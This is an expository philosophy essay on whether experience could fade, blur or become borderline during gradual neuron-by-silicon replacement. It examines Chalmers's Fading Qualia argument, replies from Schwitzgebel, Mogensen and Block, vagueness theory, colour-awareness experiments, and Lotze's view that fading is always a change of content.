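# Borderline and partial consciousness: whether fading experience can be imagined, and whether seeing pink for red describes it

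## Five ways in which experience might be less than full

Gradual replacement is a thought experiment in which a surgeon replaces the neurons of a living brain, a few at a time, with artificial parts that do the same work, until no neurons remain. Philosophers use it to ask what a thing has to be made of to have experiences. If brain tissue can support experiences and silicon cannot, the patient has experiences before the operation, the resulting machine has none, and something must happen to the experiences in between. Proposals about what happens include a weaker experience, a sudden end, a state that is neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and an experience that stays the same until it is gone.

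In a much-discussed version, from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) imagines a spectator at a basketball game. He has a throbbing headache, smells junk food, and hears fans shouting as he watches players in bright red and yellow uniforms. A silicon chip replaces one of his neurons. Transducers on the chip convert the electrical and chemical signals that used to reach the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes on that signal and sends out the result in electrical and chemical form. Next, a chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, and a digital connection between the two chips replaces the chemical one. The replacements continue until the whole brain is silicon. Chalmers supposes, for the sake of argument, that the final system has no experience, and he calls the person about halfway along Joe. The question is what the game is like for Joe.

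Asking Joe what he is experiencing will not settle the matter, because he is a functional isomorph of the original spectator, which means that his parts have the same causal organization. Each part of one system corresponds to a part of the other with matching possible states, and the parts affect one another, respond to inputs and produce outputs in the same pattern. The match must be detailed enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. A description of the brain as two interacting hemispheres would be far too coarse, but Chalmers thinks that the level of single neurons is probably fine enough. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a person's sleeping twin might count as his isomorph. Joe therefore exclaims about the bright uniforms exactly as the spectator would, whatever he is experiencing, if anything. From this Chalmers goes on to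 argue that Joe's experience has not faded at all.

"Experience" and "consciousness" mean the same thing in this debate, and are easiest to define by example. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, asks his readers to look around, to pinch the skin on the back of one hand, and to consider whom they would bring back from the dead. The resulting visual sensations, mild pain, and thoughts or images share an obvious property, which is consciousness. Other mental states and processes seem to lack it, such as a person's knowledge that Obama was president in 2010 when she is not thinking about it, or the fine adjustments that keep her upright as she walks. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is "something it's like" to be in a conscious state. A dreamer is conscious in this sense, though people sometimes call her unconscious. The definition doesn't specify what consciousness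 consists of, so people who disagree about whether silicon systems could be conscious can still use it.

The content of an experience also needs to be distinguished from its vehicle. The content is what the experience presents, such as a bright red shirt. The vehicle is the physical state or activity that carries the content, as ink carries a sentence. With ink, the two can vary independently, since pale ink can spell the words "bright red". The surgeon who replaces neurons works on the vehicle. It is a further question how that affects the content, and whether it could change the experience in any other way.

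### What "faded" and "partial" could mean

Chalmers describes Joe's condition in several ways. Joe might see tepid pink and murky brown, or have the faintest of red and yellow experiences, or find that everything has darkened almost to black. The roar of the crowd might have become a distant rumble and his headache a twinge. These descriptions do not obviously describe one kind of loss, and other writers have proposed conditions that fit none of them, so at least five ways in which experience might be less than full need separate names.

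The most familiar of the five ways is a change of content. A red shirt that has been washed too often looks pink, and someone who looks at it now experiences a different colour from the one she saw when it was new. If Joe's case is like this, the uniform in front of him is red but his experience presents it as pink. We can call this pink-for-red replacement.

Intensity is how strong or vivid an experience is. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato, then shuts her eyes and pictures it, may picture the very same red less vividly than she saw it. If only the intensity of Joe's experience dropped, he would still experience bright red, but weakly. It is not certain that intensity can vary on its own. When aspirin eases a headache, the sufferer may have the same pain less intensely, or she may have a milder pain, which would be a change of content. The broader idea that one state or creature can be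 more conscious than another is also open to dispute. Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, argues that its truth depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, though he thinks most of them imply it.

Parts of an experience can also go missing while the rest stays the same, as when a heavy cold takes away the smell of dinner but not the sight of it. This is partial consciousness, in which experience is determinate but lacks, say, all vision or half of the visual field. The philosopher John Searle, in a passage Chalmers quotes, imagines a replacement patient who finds the area of his conscious experience shrinking. Schwitzgebel describes an extreme form, in which the visual field closes in until only a tiny gray dot remains at the centre.

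The strangest of the five is a reduction in quantity, where there is less of an experience but its quality is unchanged. When two patients have exactly the same toothache, there is more pain than when one has it, even though neither tooth hurts more. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that if someone made an atom-for-atom copy of a brain in severe pain, there would likewise be two painful experiences of the same quality, not one shared by both brains. Otherwise making the copy would add no suffering, and there would be no moral reason against it on that score. He then imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind, with a sheet of insulation slicing every wire lengthwise. A perfect insulator leaves two computers and two experiences, while a very leaky one leaves a single computer. From cases like this, which involve unreliable components or incomplete duplication, he concludes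 that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction. Applied to Joe, this would mean that his experience has the same bright red as the spectator's, but there is less of it.

Finally, it might be indeterminate whether there is any experience. Schwitzgebel's blog post *On the Apparent Inconceivability of Borderline Cases of Consciousness* (2021) gives waking from anaesthesia or dreamless sleep as a possible everyday example. The sleeper has no experience beforehand and certainly has some later, but in between there may be a moment of borderline consciousness, when it is neither determinately true nor determinately false that she has any. Whether this ever occurs is controversial, so the example is less secure than the others. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, places Joe in this category. He distinguishes this indeterminacy from Bostrom's proposal that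 there can be less experience in the way that there is less pain with one sufferer than with two.

| What is less than full | Everyday illustration | Joe at the game | Does Joe determinately have some experience? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A washed-out red shirt looks pink | Pink where the spectator sees bright red | Yes |
| Intensity | A tomato pictured with the eyes shut | Bright red, less vivid | Yes |
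| Parts | Dinner with a heavy cold | The sight of the game without the noise | Yes |
| Quantity | One patient with a toothache instead of two | The same bright red, but less of that experience | Yes |
| Presence | A moment of waking from anaesthesia, perhaps | No settled fact about whether he sees anything | No |

Some descriptions of Joe could go in more than one row. Chalmers also supposes, for instance, that Joe no longer experiences many of the differences between shades, so reds that look distinct to the spectator look alike to Joe. One could call that a change in content or a loss of parts. Several kinds of loss could also happen together.

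### Blurred experiences are still experiences

Borderline consciousness is easy to confuse with indeterminate content, which is much more ordinary. Schwitzgebel uses three examples to illustrate that a person can determinately have an experience whose content is indeterminate in some respect. A person can picture a speckled hen without picturing any particular number of speckles. She can see a line of print out of the corner of her eye without seeing which words are in it. With a name on the tip of her tongue, she may have a sense of its length and first letter but still not have the name.

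The haze after waking is the same kind of case as the hen. A person who has just woken may not know where she is, or may be unable to tell the room from the end of a dream. Most people can remember how such confusion feels, and anyone who is determinately having confused experiences is determinately conscious. A borderline moment would have to come earlier, when it was not quite right either to say or to deny that she was having confused experiences.

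An exchange beneath the blog post shows how easily partial consciousness is confused with borderline consciousness. A reader who had undergone retinal surgery under local anaesthetic remembered hearing the surgeon and the anaesthesiologist talk, without being aware of what they were saying. The experience came in patches, and the reader proposed counting it as a borderline case because a few patches of experience seemed comparable to a few hairs on a nearly bald head. Schwitzgebel replied that if there was determinately some experience, even a little, then the patient was determinately conscious in the sense at issue. He allowed that one might call a whole creature "conscious" in a way that requires more than a little experience, and then patchiness could make a borderline case. But that changes what the word applies to, and on the definition by example, the patient's experience was partial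 consciousness at most, with gaps in time instead of gaps in the visual field, unless some moments were themselves borderline.

### Baldness, heaps and exact lines

"Neither determinately true nor determinately false" is a phrase from the theory of vagueness. A term is vague if it has borderline cases. *Vagueness* (Varzi 2003) gives the examples of Picasso, who was clearly bald, and the Count of Monte Cristo, who clearly was not. For some people in between, neither verdict seems right, because neither the concept of baldness nor the way people use the word specifies an exact number of hairs. Other properties have no borderline cases, such as being exactly four, which a number either is or is not, however close it comes.

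A case can be hard to judge without being borderline in the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy who may or may not be obese. His mother cannot tell by looking at him, so she works out his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive she consults a weight-for-height chart. Each method may settle cases that the previous one left open. The boy is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle whether he is obese. Likewise, the fact that no one can tell whether Joe is conscious does not by itself make him a borderline case of consciousness.

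Vague terms give rise to the sorites, or heap, paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, since a single grain can hardly make the difference. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap. The argument also runs backwards, from a million grains to the conclusion that one grain is a heap. The paradox needs a series in which neighbours differ only slightly, and a term that is true at one end and false at the other. Replacing neurons one at a time supplies such a series for "conscious", at least if the final system has no experience. Two responses to the paradox affect what can be said about the middle of the series.

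Supervaluationism treats the indeterminacy as real and explains it through sharpenings, which are the admissible ways of drawing an exact line for a vague term. A sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. If an admissible line for "heap" could fall anywhere from 20 grains to 200, then "ten grains make a heap" is false and "a thousand grains make a heap" is true, while "a hundred grains make a heap" is neither, because it is true only on the sharpenings that put the line at 100 or lower. (The limits of 20 and 200 are themselves probably too exact, since "borderline" seems to have borderline cases too.) The claim that one more grain never turns a non-heap into a heap is false, because on every sharpening some grain does. But that grain differs from one sharpening to another, so no sentence of the form "the line falls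 at the hundredth grain" is true on all of them. The paradox therefore fails, though no particular step in it is the one that goes wrong. Critics find this evasive, because the supervaluationist asserts that there is a threshold and then adds that she does not mean a sharp one.

Epistemicists think there is a sharp boundary. On their view, some exact number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, one step in the paradox is false, and vagueness is our ignorance of which step it is. Timothy Williamson, who defends the view, holds that the total pattern of speakers' use of a word fixes its boundary, and that nobody can survey that pattern. He also argues that we could not know the boundary even by judging cases well. Suppose the line for "heap" falls at 100 grains. Someone who says that 100 grains make a heap is right, but she could easily have said the same of 99 and been wrong, so she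 is right by luck and does not know that 100 grains make a heap. Epistemicism preserves classical logic and the principle that every such sentence is either true or false, though even its proponents grant that it is hard to believe.

If "conscious" is vague, a supervaluationist can say that, in the middle of the series, "Joe has some experience" is neither true nor false. An epistemicist has to say that it is one or the other, and that we cannot know which if Joe is close enough to the line. Schwitzgebel writes as though borderline cases are indeterminate, but he suggests that epistemicists can still join the discussion by asking whether "conscious" is more like "green", whose exact edge is hard to find and seldom worth finding, or more like a physics term for an electron's lowest energy state, which an electron is either in or not.

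## The half-replaced brain and the claim that its owner would notice

Chalmers tells the story of the basketball spectator to show that silicon can support experience if its organization is right, not to find out whether "conscious" is a vague word. Arguments about this had reached a stand-off. Some philosophers find it absurd that the population of China, or a network of water pipes, could have experiences just because its organization matched that of a brain. Chalmers answers that it seems equally absurd for a hundred billion neurons to produce experiences, and yet they do. He therefore looks for a consequence of the opposing view that its own supporters would find hard to accept, and his example is Joe, the half-replaced spectator.

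He calls the result the Fading Qualia argument. ("Qualia" are the properties that make up what it is like to have an experience, such as the look of red.) He published it in 1995 and again in his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*, and its steps are these:

1. Suppose that a silicon isomorph of a conscious person could have no experience at all. Call this isomorph Robot.
2. Then there is a series of systems running from the person to Robot, in which each system differs from the one before by a single neuron and all of them have the same functional organization.
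3. Along the series, experience either disappears suddenly, having been rich one step earlier, or fades gradually.
4. Experience does not disappear suddenly, since that would require a break in the laws of nature unlike any other.
5. Experience does not fade gradually, since somewhere in the middle there would be a rational, conscious person who was wrong about everything he was experiencing.
6. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experiences.

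Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, a handout for students, reduces Chalmers's argument to two premises: that if isomorphs without experience are possible, fading qualia are possible too, and that fading qualia are not possible. This version is easier to remember, but it omits the possibility that experience ends suddenly, which Chalmers must also argue against. Some critics also deny that fading and a sudden end are the only options. Mogensen, for example, thinks it may be indeterminate whether Joe has any experience.

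"Possible" here means naturally possible, or compatible with the laws of nature. Chalmers grants that an isomorph without experience is intelligible and may be logically possible. A world without relativity is also intelligible, but that isn't evidence against relativity. So in steps 4 and 5 he claims only that certain things do not happen in the actual world, and he presents this as the most plausible view rather than a proven one. Someone who insists that silicon cannot be conscious can still accept that experience ends suddenly or that Joe is deluded, though Chalmers considers either conclusion hard to accept.

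Chalmers is defending a principle he calls organizational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have experiences of exactly the same kind. A surgeon in the story could also replace the neurons with tiny people who pass signals to one another, and the same steps would lead to the conclusion that the population of China, with the right organization, has experiences. But the principle covers only isomorphs, meaning systems that share the same organization. Mogensen points out that it could be true even if nothing except a neuron could do a neuron's job, in which case the spectator would have no silicon isomorph. Chalmers sees no reason why an artificial neuron should be impossible in principle, given that artificial limbs already exist.

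### A sudden end

If replacing one neuron could end a rich experience, a surgeon could make the whole experience of the basketball game vanish and return by swapping that neuron for its chip and back again. Chalmers finds this close to bizarre. He also sees no reason why the experience should end when half of the neurons remain, for example, rather than a quarter. The surgeon could even replace the crucial neuron a few molecules at a time, and then swapping a few molecules would make the difference between a full experience and none. He argues that in every fundamental law known so far, one magnitude depends continuously on another, and that continuous dependencies never combine to produce a discontinuous one.

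The blinking may be less bizarre than it seems. Mogensen notes that some researchers take seriously the idea that ordinary experience is a series of separate frames with gaps between them. If this is right, people never notice the gaps, because nobody is "there" during a gap to notice anything. This doesn't answer Chalmers's other objection, that any particular stopping point would be arbitrary.

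In the draft paper *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides gives two examples of small changes with abrupt effects. In the first, someone cuts through a rope fibre by fibre until the vase hanging from it drops and smashes. The second is the photoelectric effect, in which light just below a threshold frequency frees no electrons from a piece of metal, while light just above it frees some. Chalmers could say that the vase passes through every height between the rope and the floor. The electron is a better counterexample, since it either leaves the metal or stays. But physicists can explain why the threshold is where it is. Below it, a particle of light does not carry enough energy to free an electron. It is hard to think of a similar reason why experience should need a minimum of exactly fifty billion neurons.

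Sebastián and Martínez, whose 2024 paper Mogensen discusses, defend a sudden end with an equation. They treat the vividness of a person's experience, H, as changing over time at the rate

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. When L is 0, a vivid experience settles at H = 1. As L decreases, the level at which H settles decreases too, but it is still about 0.71 when L reaches −0.25. If L drops any further, H can no longer settle anywhere except at zero, so the loss of one more neuron takes a fairly vivid experience to nothing.

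Mogensen objects that they give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, the fading would be steeper at the end but would still occur, because H would take every value between 0.71 and 0. Without further assumptions, nobody can say whether the fall would be quick or slow. While it lasted, the patient would be in Joe's position, having a weak experience but the opinions of someone with a strong one.

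### What Joe gets wrong

Chalmers does not commit himself to any one of his descriptions of Joe, and he thinks there are probably ways of fading that nobody can conceive. He settles on the faded pink, the distant rumble and the twinge of a headache to have something definite to discuss. Pink may not be a good description of a faded red experience, but the argument requires only that experiences stop being bright before they vanish and that some distinctions between shades disappear before the rest. If every shade stayed bright and distinct until all of them vanished together, that would be another case of experience ending suddenly.

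Joe is unaware of any of this. He praises the bright red uniforms, claims to see differences between shades that look identical to him, and may complain about noise that he barely hears. He is not lying. If what a person believes depends on how his brain functions, Joe believes everything that the spectator believes. Chalmers can accept that Robot would be wrong in this way, since if Robot has no experience there is, in a sense, nobody there to be wrong. But Joe does have experiences, and he is wrong about all of them and cannot find out, even though he reasons well. Chalmers argues that in every familiar case, conscious beings can generally form accurate judgements about their experience unless they are distracted or irrational. He regards this as one of the most conspicuous empirical facts about consciousness, so he finds Joe's case unbelievable.

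Experience fades in ordinary life, for instance when someone falls asleep, but the person's abilities fade with it. A drowsy person does not believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Chalmers makes the same point about dogs, whose experience of colour is poorer than a human's and who are correspondingly worse at telling colours apart. Joe's case is unlike anything in everyday life because his experience has faded but he functions as before, and can still tell apart any two wavelengths that the spectator can.

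In Searle's version of the story, the patient does notice. As the chips go in, his field of experience shrinks. The doctors hold up a red object and ask him what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, say "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually his experience shrinks to nothing, while his outward behaviour stays the same. The patient has true beliefs about his experience but cannot express them.

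Chalmers replies that there is no room in the system for those beliefs. Without the operation, the patient would have been thinking what a nice basketball game it was, and his neurons and chips together now do exactly what his neurons would have done then. The remaining neurons are a subset of the ones that would have supported that thought, and Searle is surely not suggesting that the silicon supports the new thought that something terrible is happening. Only a very strong form of dualism would allow the patient to feel amazement that corresponds to nothing in his head. (Searle also considers a patient whom the chips slowly paralyse, but that patient is no longer an isomorph, so he is irrelevant to the argument.) The reply assumes that systems that function in the same way have the same beliefs. Someone who thinks that beliefs need biology, as experiences might, could say that Joe loses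 some of his old beliefs as his neurons are replaced. Joe would then be less mistaken, but he still would not gain the new belief that he is going blind.

Chalmers allows for a continuum of cases between full experience and none, and objects to the cases in the middle because the people in them would be so badly mistaken. Some readers instead take his argument for a heap argument, because the replacements form a series of tiny steps. The premises of a heap argument would be that the spectator is conscious and that replacing one neuron never makes a conscious system unconscious, and the conclusion would be that Robot is conscious. Anyone who refuses to call a single grain a heap could refuse that conclusion too. Mogensen agrees that Chalmers does not rely on the premise about single neurons. If experience faded gradually, one neuron could make the difference between a very faint experience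 and none. Chalmers seems to allow for that, but step 4 rules out a drop from a rich experience to none.

The Dancing Qualia argument applies similar reasoning to isomorphs whose experiences are of a different kind, say blue where the spectator's are red. If replacing the brain with silicon made that difference, then among the systems with 10 percent replaced, 20 percent, and so on, two neighbours must have noticeably different experiences, since ten unnoticeable steps can't lead from red to blue. A surgeon takes the circuit in which those neighbours differ, installs a silicon version beside the patient's neural one, and connects both to a switch. Each flip of the switch changes the patient's experience of the apple on the desk from red to blue, or back. But since the two circuits function identically, he doesn't flinch, exclaim, or even lose his train of thought. Chalmers adds a worry for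 anyone who accepts this: molecules in the brain are always changing in ways that make no difference to its functioning, so everyone's experiences might be changing unnoticed all the time. In 1995 he thought Dancing Qualia the more powerful of his two arguments, because the change is immediate and the patient is paying full attention. According to Mogensen, he now thinks the Fading Qualia argument is stronger.

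### How much people fail to notice

Both arguments depend on the premise that a rational person would notice if his experience were very different from what he took it to be. Schwitzgebel has objected that ordinary people make mistakes like Joe's. When asked how much they are experiencing at a given moment, some describe a wide and detailed visual field together with sounds, smells and the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others report only one or two things at a time, and say that they have no experience of their feet until they think about them. Schwitzgebel doesn't believe that these people merely use words differently, or that their experiences differ as much as their descriptions. If he is right, at least one group is badly wrong about its own experience. The mistake could arise because someone who checks whether she can feel her shoes may create the feeling by checking, much as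 a child might think the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever she opens the door.

This makes Joe somewhat easier to believe in, but the disagreement is about experiences people are not paying attention to. Nobody in the debate claims that someone looking hard at a tomato may be wrong about whether it looks bright red.

Change blindness, the failure to notice a large change in a scene, comes a little closer. *Keeping it real*, a review of research on visual cognition, mentions a favourite classroom demonstration in which a turbine engine repeatedly disappears and reappears in plain sight, and half the class misses it. If these students experienced the engine, their experience changed without their noticing. If they did not, those who thought they were taking in the whole picture were wrong. But the review also describes such experiments as isolated and artificial, and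 its theme is that people easily get around these limits when they act naturally in natural surroundings.

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, came nearer to natural conditions by using virtual reality. In their main experiment, 160 people wore headsets that surrounded them with filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal or a dance group in the street. Their only task was to look around, and each saw five scenes for twenty seconds apiece. Nothing unusual happened in the first four. Seven seconds into the fifth, a computer tracking their eyes began to drain the colour from everything outside a circle around wherever they were looking. The draining took five seconds, and for the remaining eight, everything outside the circle was black and white. Inside the circle, the colour was at full strength only near the centre and weakened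 towards the edge.

The experimenters assigned forty people to each of four sizes of circle. The smallest had a radius of 10 degrees of visual angle, or about 10 centimetres at arm's length, and took up less than 5 percent of the visual field. Afterwards they asked each participant four questions, starting with whether she had noticed anything strange and ending with whether she had noticed anything different about the colours. Then they put her back in the scene and showed her the effect. They counted her as unaware only if she had answered no to every question and then confirmed that she had missed the effect the first time.

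| Radius of the coloured circle | Participants who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

Every participant could see that the colour was missing once the experimenters pointed it out, and all of them were astonished at having missed it. So the cause was not simply a lack of colour receptors towards the edge of the retina. In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the effect watched for it and pressed a button when they saw the colour go. They did much better. On average, they missed the change half the time when the circle's radius was about 37.5 degrees. Even a circle of that size takes up less than a third of the visual field in everyday viewing.

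A small follow-up by Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), the conference poster *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, tested whether familiarity with a place makes the loss of colour easier to notice. Twelve people studied five scenes in virtual reality. Before turning their heads towards part of a scene, six saw a neighbouring part that they had studied, and the other six saw a plain grey image. On the last turn, the view was black and white except for a circle in the middle. In the first group, 33 percent noticed the loss of colour, and nobody in the second group did. The poster presents this difference as significant, but each person had only one such turn, so the 33 percent is two people. If two of the twelve would have noticed regardless of what they saw beforehand, chance alone would put both in the first group almost a quarter of the time.

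Cohen and colleagues changed what people were looking at, not their brains, which limits what we can conclude about Joe from their results. The participants were certainly wrong about the scene, but less clearly wrong about their experience. Perhaps their brains filled in the missing colour, and their experience was as colourful as they took it to be. Perhaps the edges of the scene did look grey, and they overlooked it. Or perhaps the edges of a scene never look very colourful, even when the colour is there, and people are wrong about what their experience is normally like. Cohen and colleagues also cannot rule out that some participants noticed the change but forgot it before the questions began, though they think this is unlikely. A participant made a mistake like Joe's only if she overlooked greyness in her own experience or had a false idea of how colourful it usually is.

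Joe's mistake would also be much larger. The participants failed to notice, for a few seconds, that colour was missing from the edges of their vision. The experimenters always left colour at the centre of their gaze, whereas Joe is looking straight at the uniforms. The study is good evidence that people are poor judges of their peripheral vision, but it gives little reason to think that someone could stare at a shirt that looked pink to him and believe that it looked bright red.

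### Denial of blindness, and what counts as pathology

Anton syndrome, in which blind people deny that they are blind, is a better precedent for the size of Joe's mistake. Mogensen compares them to a replacement patient who has lost his visual experience without noticing. If such people exist, he says, Chalmers has to explain why it is so much harder to believe in the replacement patient.

Chalmers argues that people who deny their blindness are not fully rational. They confabulate, and someone whose belief-forming mechanisms are impaired might believe anything, including that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly, draws reasonable conclusions from his beliefs, and shows no sign of a psychiatric disorder. Chalmers's premise is therefore only that rational people whose cognitive mechanisms are unimpaired cannot be massively mistaken about their experience.

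The philosopher Ned Block, in a 2023 book that Mogensen discusses, objects that Joe's mechanisms are impaired. Joe has a pathology, on a natural understanding of the word, because the processes he uses to introspect are misfiring completely. Chalmers infers that Joe's processes work as well as the spectator's because the two are functionally identical. Block thinks this begs the question, since it assumes that any pathology would show up in a person's functional organization.

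If someone fills a car's fuel tank with water, the gauge reads "full". Every part of the gauge works as well as it ever did, but the reading is useless as a guide to how much fuel is in the car. One mechanic might say that nothing is wrong with the gauge and another that it has failed, without either being mistaken about its parts. Those who think that silicon cannot support experience will say that Joe's introspection is like the gauge, because it works just as it did before the operation but he can no longer learn from it what he is experiencing.

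Chalmers could fall back on the narrower claim that people with Anton syndrome confabulate and Joe does not. An observer could confirm this by talking to them, without taking a view on what either experiences. The difference weakens the comparison with Anton syndrome, but it does not show that Joe is right about his experience, because a person can reason well from a false belief. Mogensen agrees with Block that Chalmers's argument needs a firmer account of what people can know through introspection. Still, he thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and he would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument.

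### A mistake that nobody could correct

Defenders of Chalmers can point to another difference between Joe and ordinary people, which is that most everyday lapses can be corrected and Joe's cannot. The participants in the virtual-reality study saw the grey as soon as the experimenters told them where to look. Joe would go on judging that the uniforms looked bright red to him, however long he studied them and whatever advice he got, because finding out the truth would change how he functions and he would no longer be an isomorph. On this view, the everyday cases show only that people overlook things in their experience that they could have noticed, not that a rational person could be permanently unable to notice them.

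Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, argues that if experience did depend on what a brain is made of, we should expect Joe to make this mistake. Suppose, to simplify, that a person introspects using a module in the middle of the brain, which checks for red experience by sending a query to the visual areas at the back. The surgeon has replaced the visual areas with silicon, and they no longer have any red experience. But the chips, by stipulation, send back the same signal the neurons would have sent, so the module registers red. Schwitzgebel compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns its red light green. A person with excellent eyesight would call the tree green, and her mistake would not mean that her eyesight was poor. He admits that real introspection is probably much less neat. But however it works, the replacement parts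 pass on the same signals as the originals, so Joe will reach the same judgements whether or not his experience has faded.

This also explains why Joe can never correct himself. The person looking at the tree could walk around the device and see the tree's true colour, but the thought experiment rules out any test that would give Joe a different signal. His permanent error follows from supposing that silicon lacks experience while requiring that his functioning stay the same, so it is not a further oddity.

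Chalmers is left with the empirical generalization that rational conscious beings are usually right about their experience. Schwitzgebel quotes with approval Block's remark that "cases with which we are familiar provide no precedent for such massive unreliability". Chalmers would count the lack of precedent as a reason to disbelieve in Joe. But every familiar case also involves a brain made entirely of living cells. People with such brains will tend to introspect well if functional organization is what matters for experience, and they could also do so if neurons are what matters. Their accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well someone with a half-silicon brain would introspect.

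Schwitzgebel grants that it would be more elegant if the spectator, Joe and Robot were all conscious and all described their experiences correctly. He also accepts a conclusion similar to Chalmers's, for a different reason. The universe probably contains many behaviourally sophisticated species, and humans would have to be improbably lucky to be among the few made of material that can support consciousness. But he does not think elegance should persuade someone who started out unsure whether Robot is conscious, since that person already suspects that nature may be inelegant in this way.

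## Whether seeing pink in place of red is a faded experience

The faded pink that Joe is supposed to see is easy to picture. But a person who looks at a pale pink shirt in good light sees pink as completely as she would see red, so her experience is not a weak version of the experience of red. If the surgeon's patient began to see pink uniforms where he used to see red ones, his experience would be different, but that alone is no reason to say he had less of it.

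Chalmers uses "red experience" to mean the kind of colour experience he usually has when he looks at red objects. By the same definition, a pink experience is the kind he usually has when he looks at pink ones. So if Joe sees pink, he experiences the uniforms as the original spectator would experience washed-out ones. Nobody would describe the original spectator, looking at washed-out uniforms, as partway to having no experience of them.

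It is also unclear why replacing neurons should produce pink in particular. When someone with an ordinary brain sees pink instead of red, her visual system responds differently and she says "pink". Joe's neurons and chips do exactly what the spectator's neurons do in response to red. Mogensen makes a similar point about activity across the whole brain. If each kind of experience is one large pattern of brain activity, the operation never replaces the pattern for bright red with the pattern for a duller colour, since it changes only what the pattern is made of. He concludes that Joe determinately does not have a muted experience. Someone could reply that the colour depends on the material as well as the pattern, but she would still need a reason to expect Joe's reds to turn paler rather than, say, bluer.

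This raises the question of whether any series of colours would amount to a gradual loss of experience. It does not refute Chalmers, who never insisted that a faded experience of red had to be pink.

### Three ways to fade a colour

Graphics software can describe a colour with three numbers. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, saturation is how far the colour is from white or grey, and brightness runs from black to the strongest light the screen can give for that colour. Bright red has a hue of 0° and a saturation and brightness of 100 percent. These numbers describe light from a screen, not anybody's experience, but they are convenient labels for the colours Joe might experience as he looks at the same red uniform.

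One way to fade the red is to lower its saturation and leave the other numbers unchanged. At 25 percent it is a pale pink, and at 0 percent it is white. A screen makes red by lighting only its red elements, and makes white by fully lighting the green and blue ones as well, so the light gets stronger as the red fades. On an ordinary screen, allowing for the eye's sensitivity to different colours, the pink is about three times as bright as the red, and the white is nearly five times as bright. Textor (2024), in *Interest in Lotze*, quotes Gustav Fechner, a nineteenth-century pioneer in the measurement of sensation, who called a sensation "intensively greater" when its object looked brighter. By that definition, Joe's sensation would grow more intense as the red faded to white.

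The red can also get darker. If the saturation stays at 100 percent while the brightness falls to 50, 25 and then 0 percent, the colour goes from bright red through maroon to black. Chalmers's murky brown is an example of this darkening, since brown is what yellow or orange looks like when it is much darker than its surroundings. But seeing black is still a visual experience. Someone who wakes in a dark, windowless room sees blackness in front of her but has no visual experience at all behind her head. A patient whose colours had all darkened to black would still have visual experience, like a person sitting in an unlit arena.

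Finally, shades can merge. Suppose that eight players wear slightly different reds and that the spectator can tell apart the shirts in all 28 possible pairs. Joe, being his isomorph, also says that the shirts in every pair look different. If Joe experiences only four shades, with two shirts in each, he is wrong about four of the pairs, and he is wrong about more pairs as more shades merge.

| Shades Joe experiences | Pairs that look different to him | Pairs he is wrong about |
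|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 28 |

At the bottom of the table, Joe cannot learn anything about the differences between the shirts from how they look to him. But he still sees eight shirts of one colour, as most people do when they watch a team.

White, black and a single uniform red are all experiences, so each procedure needs one more step to get from some experience to none. Chalmers can allow such a step if the experience it ends is already badly degraded. A visual field full of white probably does not meet that requirement. It has no distinctions in it, but it is glaring, and Chalmers says that experiences presumably stop being bright before they vanish. Black fits the requirement better. A surgeon who combined the procedures and also shrank the visual field might leave only a dark speck, whose disappearance would be a small loss by anyone's standard.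 But every step before the last would still have been a change in what Joe experienced or a loss of some part of it.

### Whether all fading is a change of content

Perhaps this is true of fading in general, and experiences have no strength of their own to lose. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Hermann Lotze held this view of sensations, and Textor reconstructs his argument. To show that sensations have a strength in addition to their content, someone would have to find two with exactly the same content but different strengths, and Lotze thought there were no such pairs. As the light dims, a sheet of white paper looks white, then increasingly dark grey, then black. A viewer could describe the whole change by pointing to successive shades on a colour chart. If her seeing had been growing weaker instead, it should have dwindled to nothing, but at the end she sees black.

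Lotze made the same claim about memory images. Textor asks his readers to imagine two kitchen tiles side by side, both exactly the same bright yellow. Can anyone recall the left tile's yellow more strongly than the right's? We can picture the left tile in better light, but then we are picturing a brighter yellow. Lotze thought people make this substitution without realizing it whenever they try to keep a colour fixed and vary only the energy with which they picture it. If he was right, a reader who tries to imagine Joe experiencing bright red very faintly will slip into imagining pink or maroon. That might explain why people so readily think of pink when describing Joe's experience.

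Loudness looks like an exception, because a tone can get louder while its pitch and timbre stay the same. In his lectures Lotze treated tones as a special case, and his student Carl Stumpf concluded that listeners hear a change in intensity as such. Textor thinks this concedes too much. Pitch and timbre identify a type of tone, but any tone a person hears must have a particular loudness, so a complete description of what someone hears has to include loudness. On this view, the distant rumble Joe may hear is a different sound from the roar, as pink is a different colour from red.

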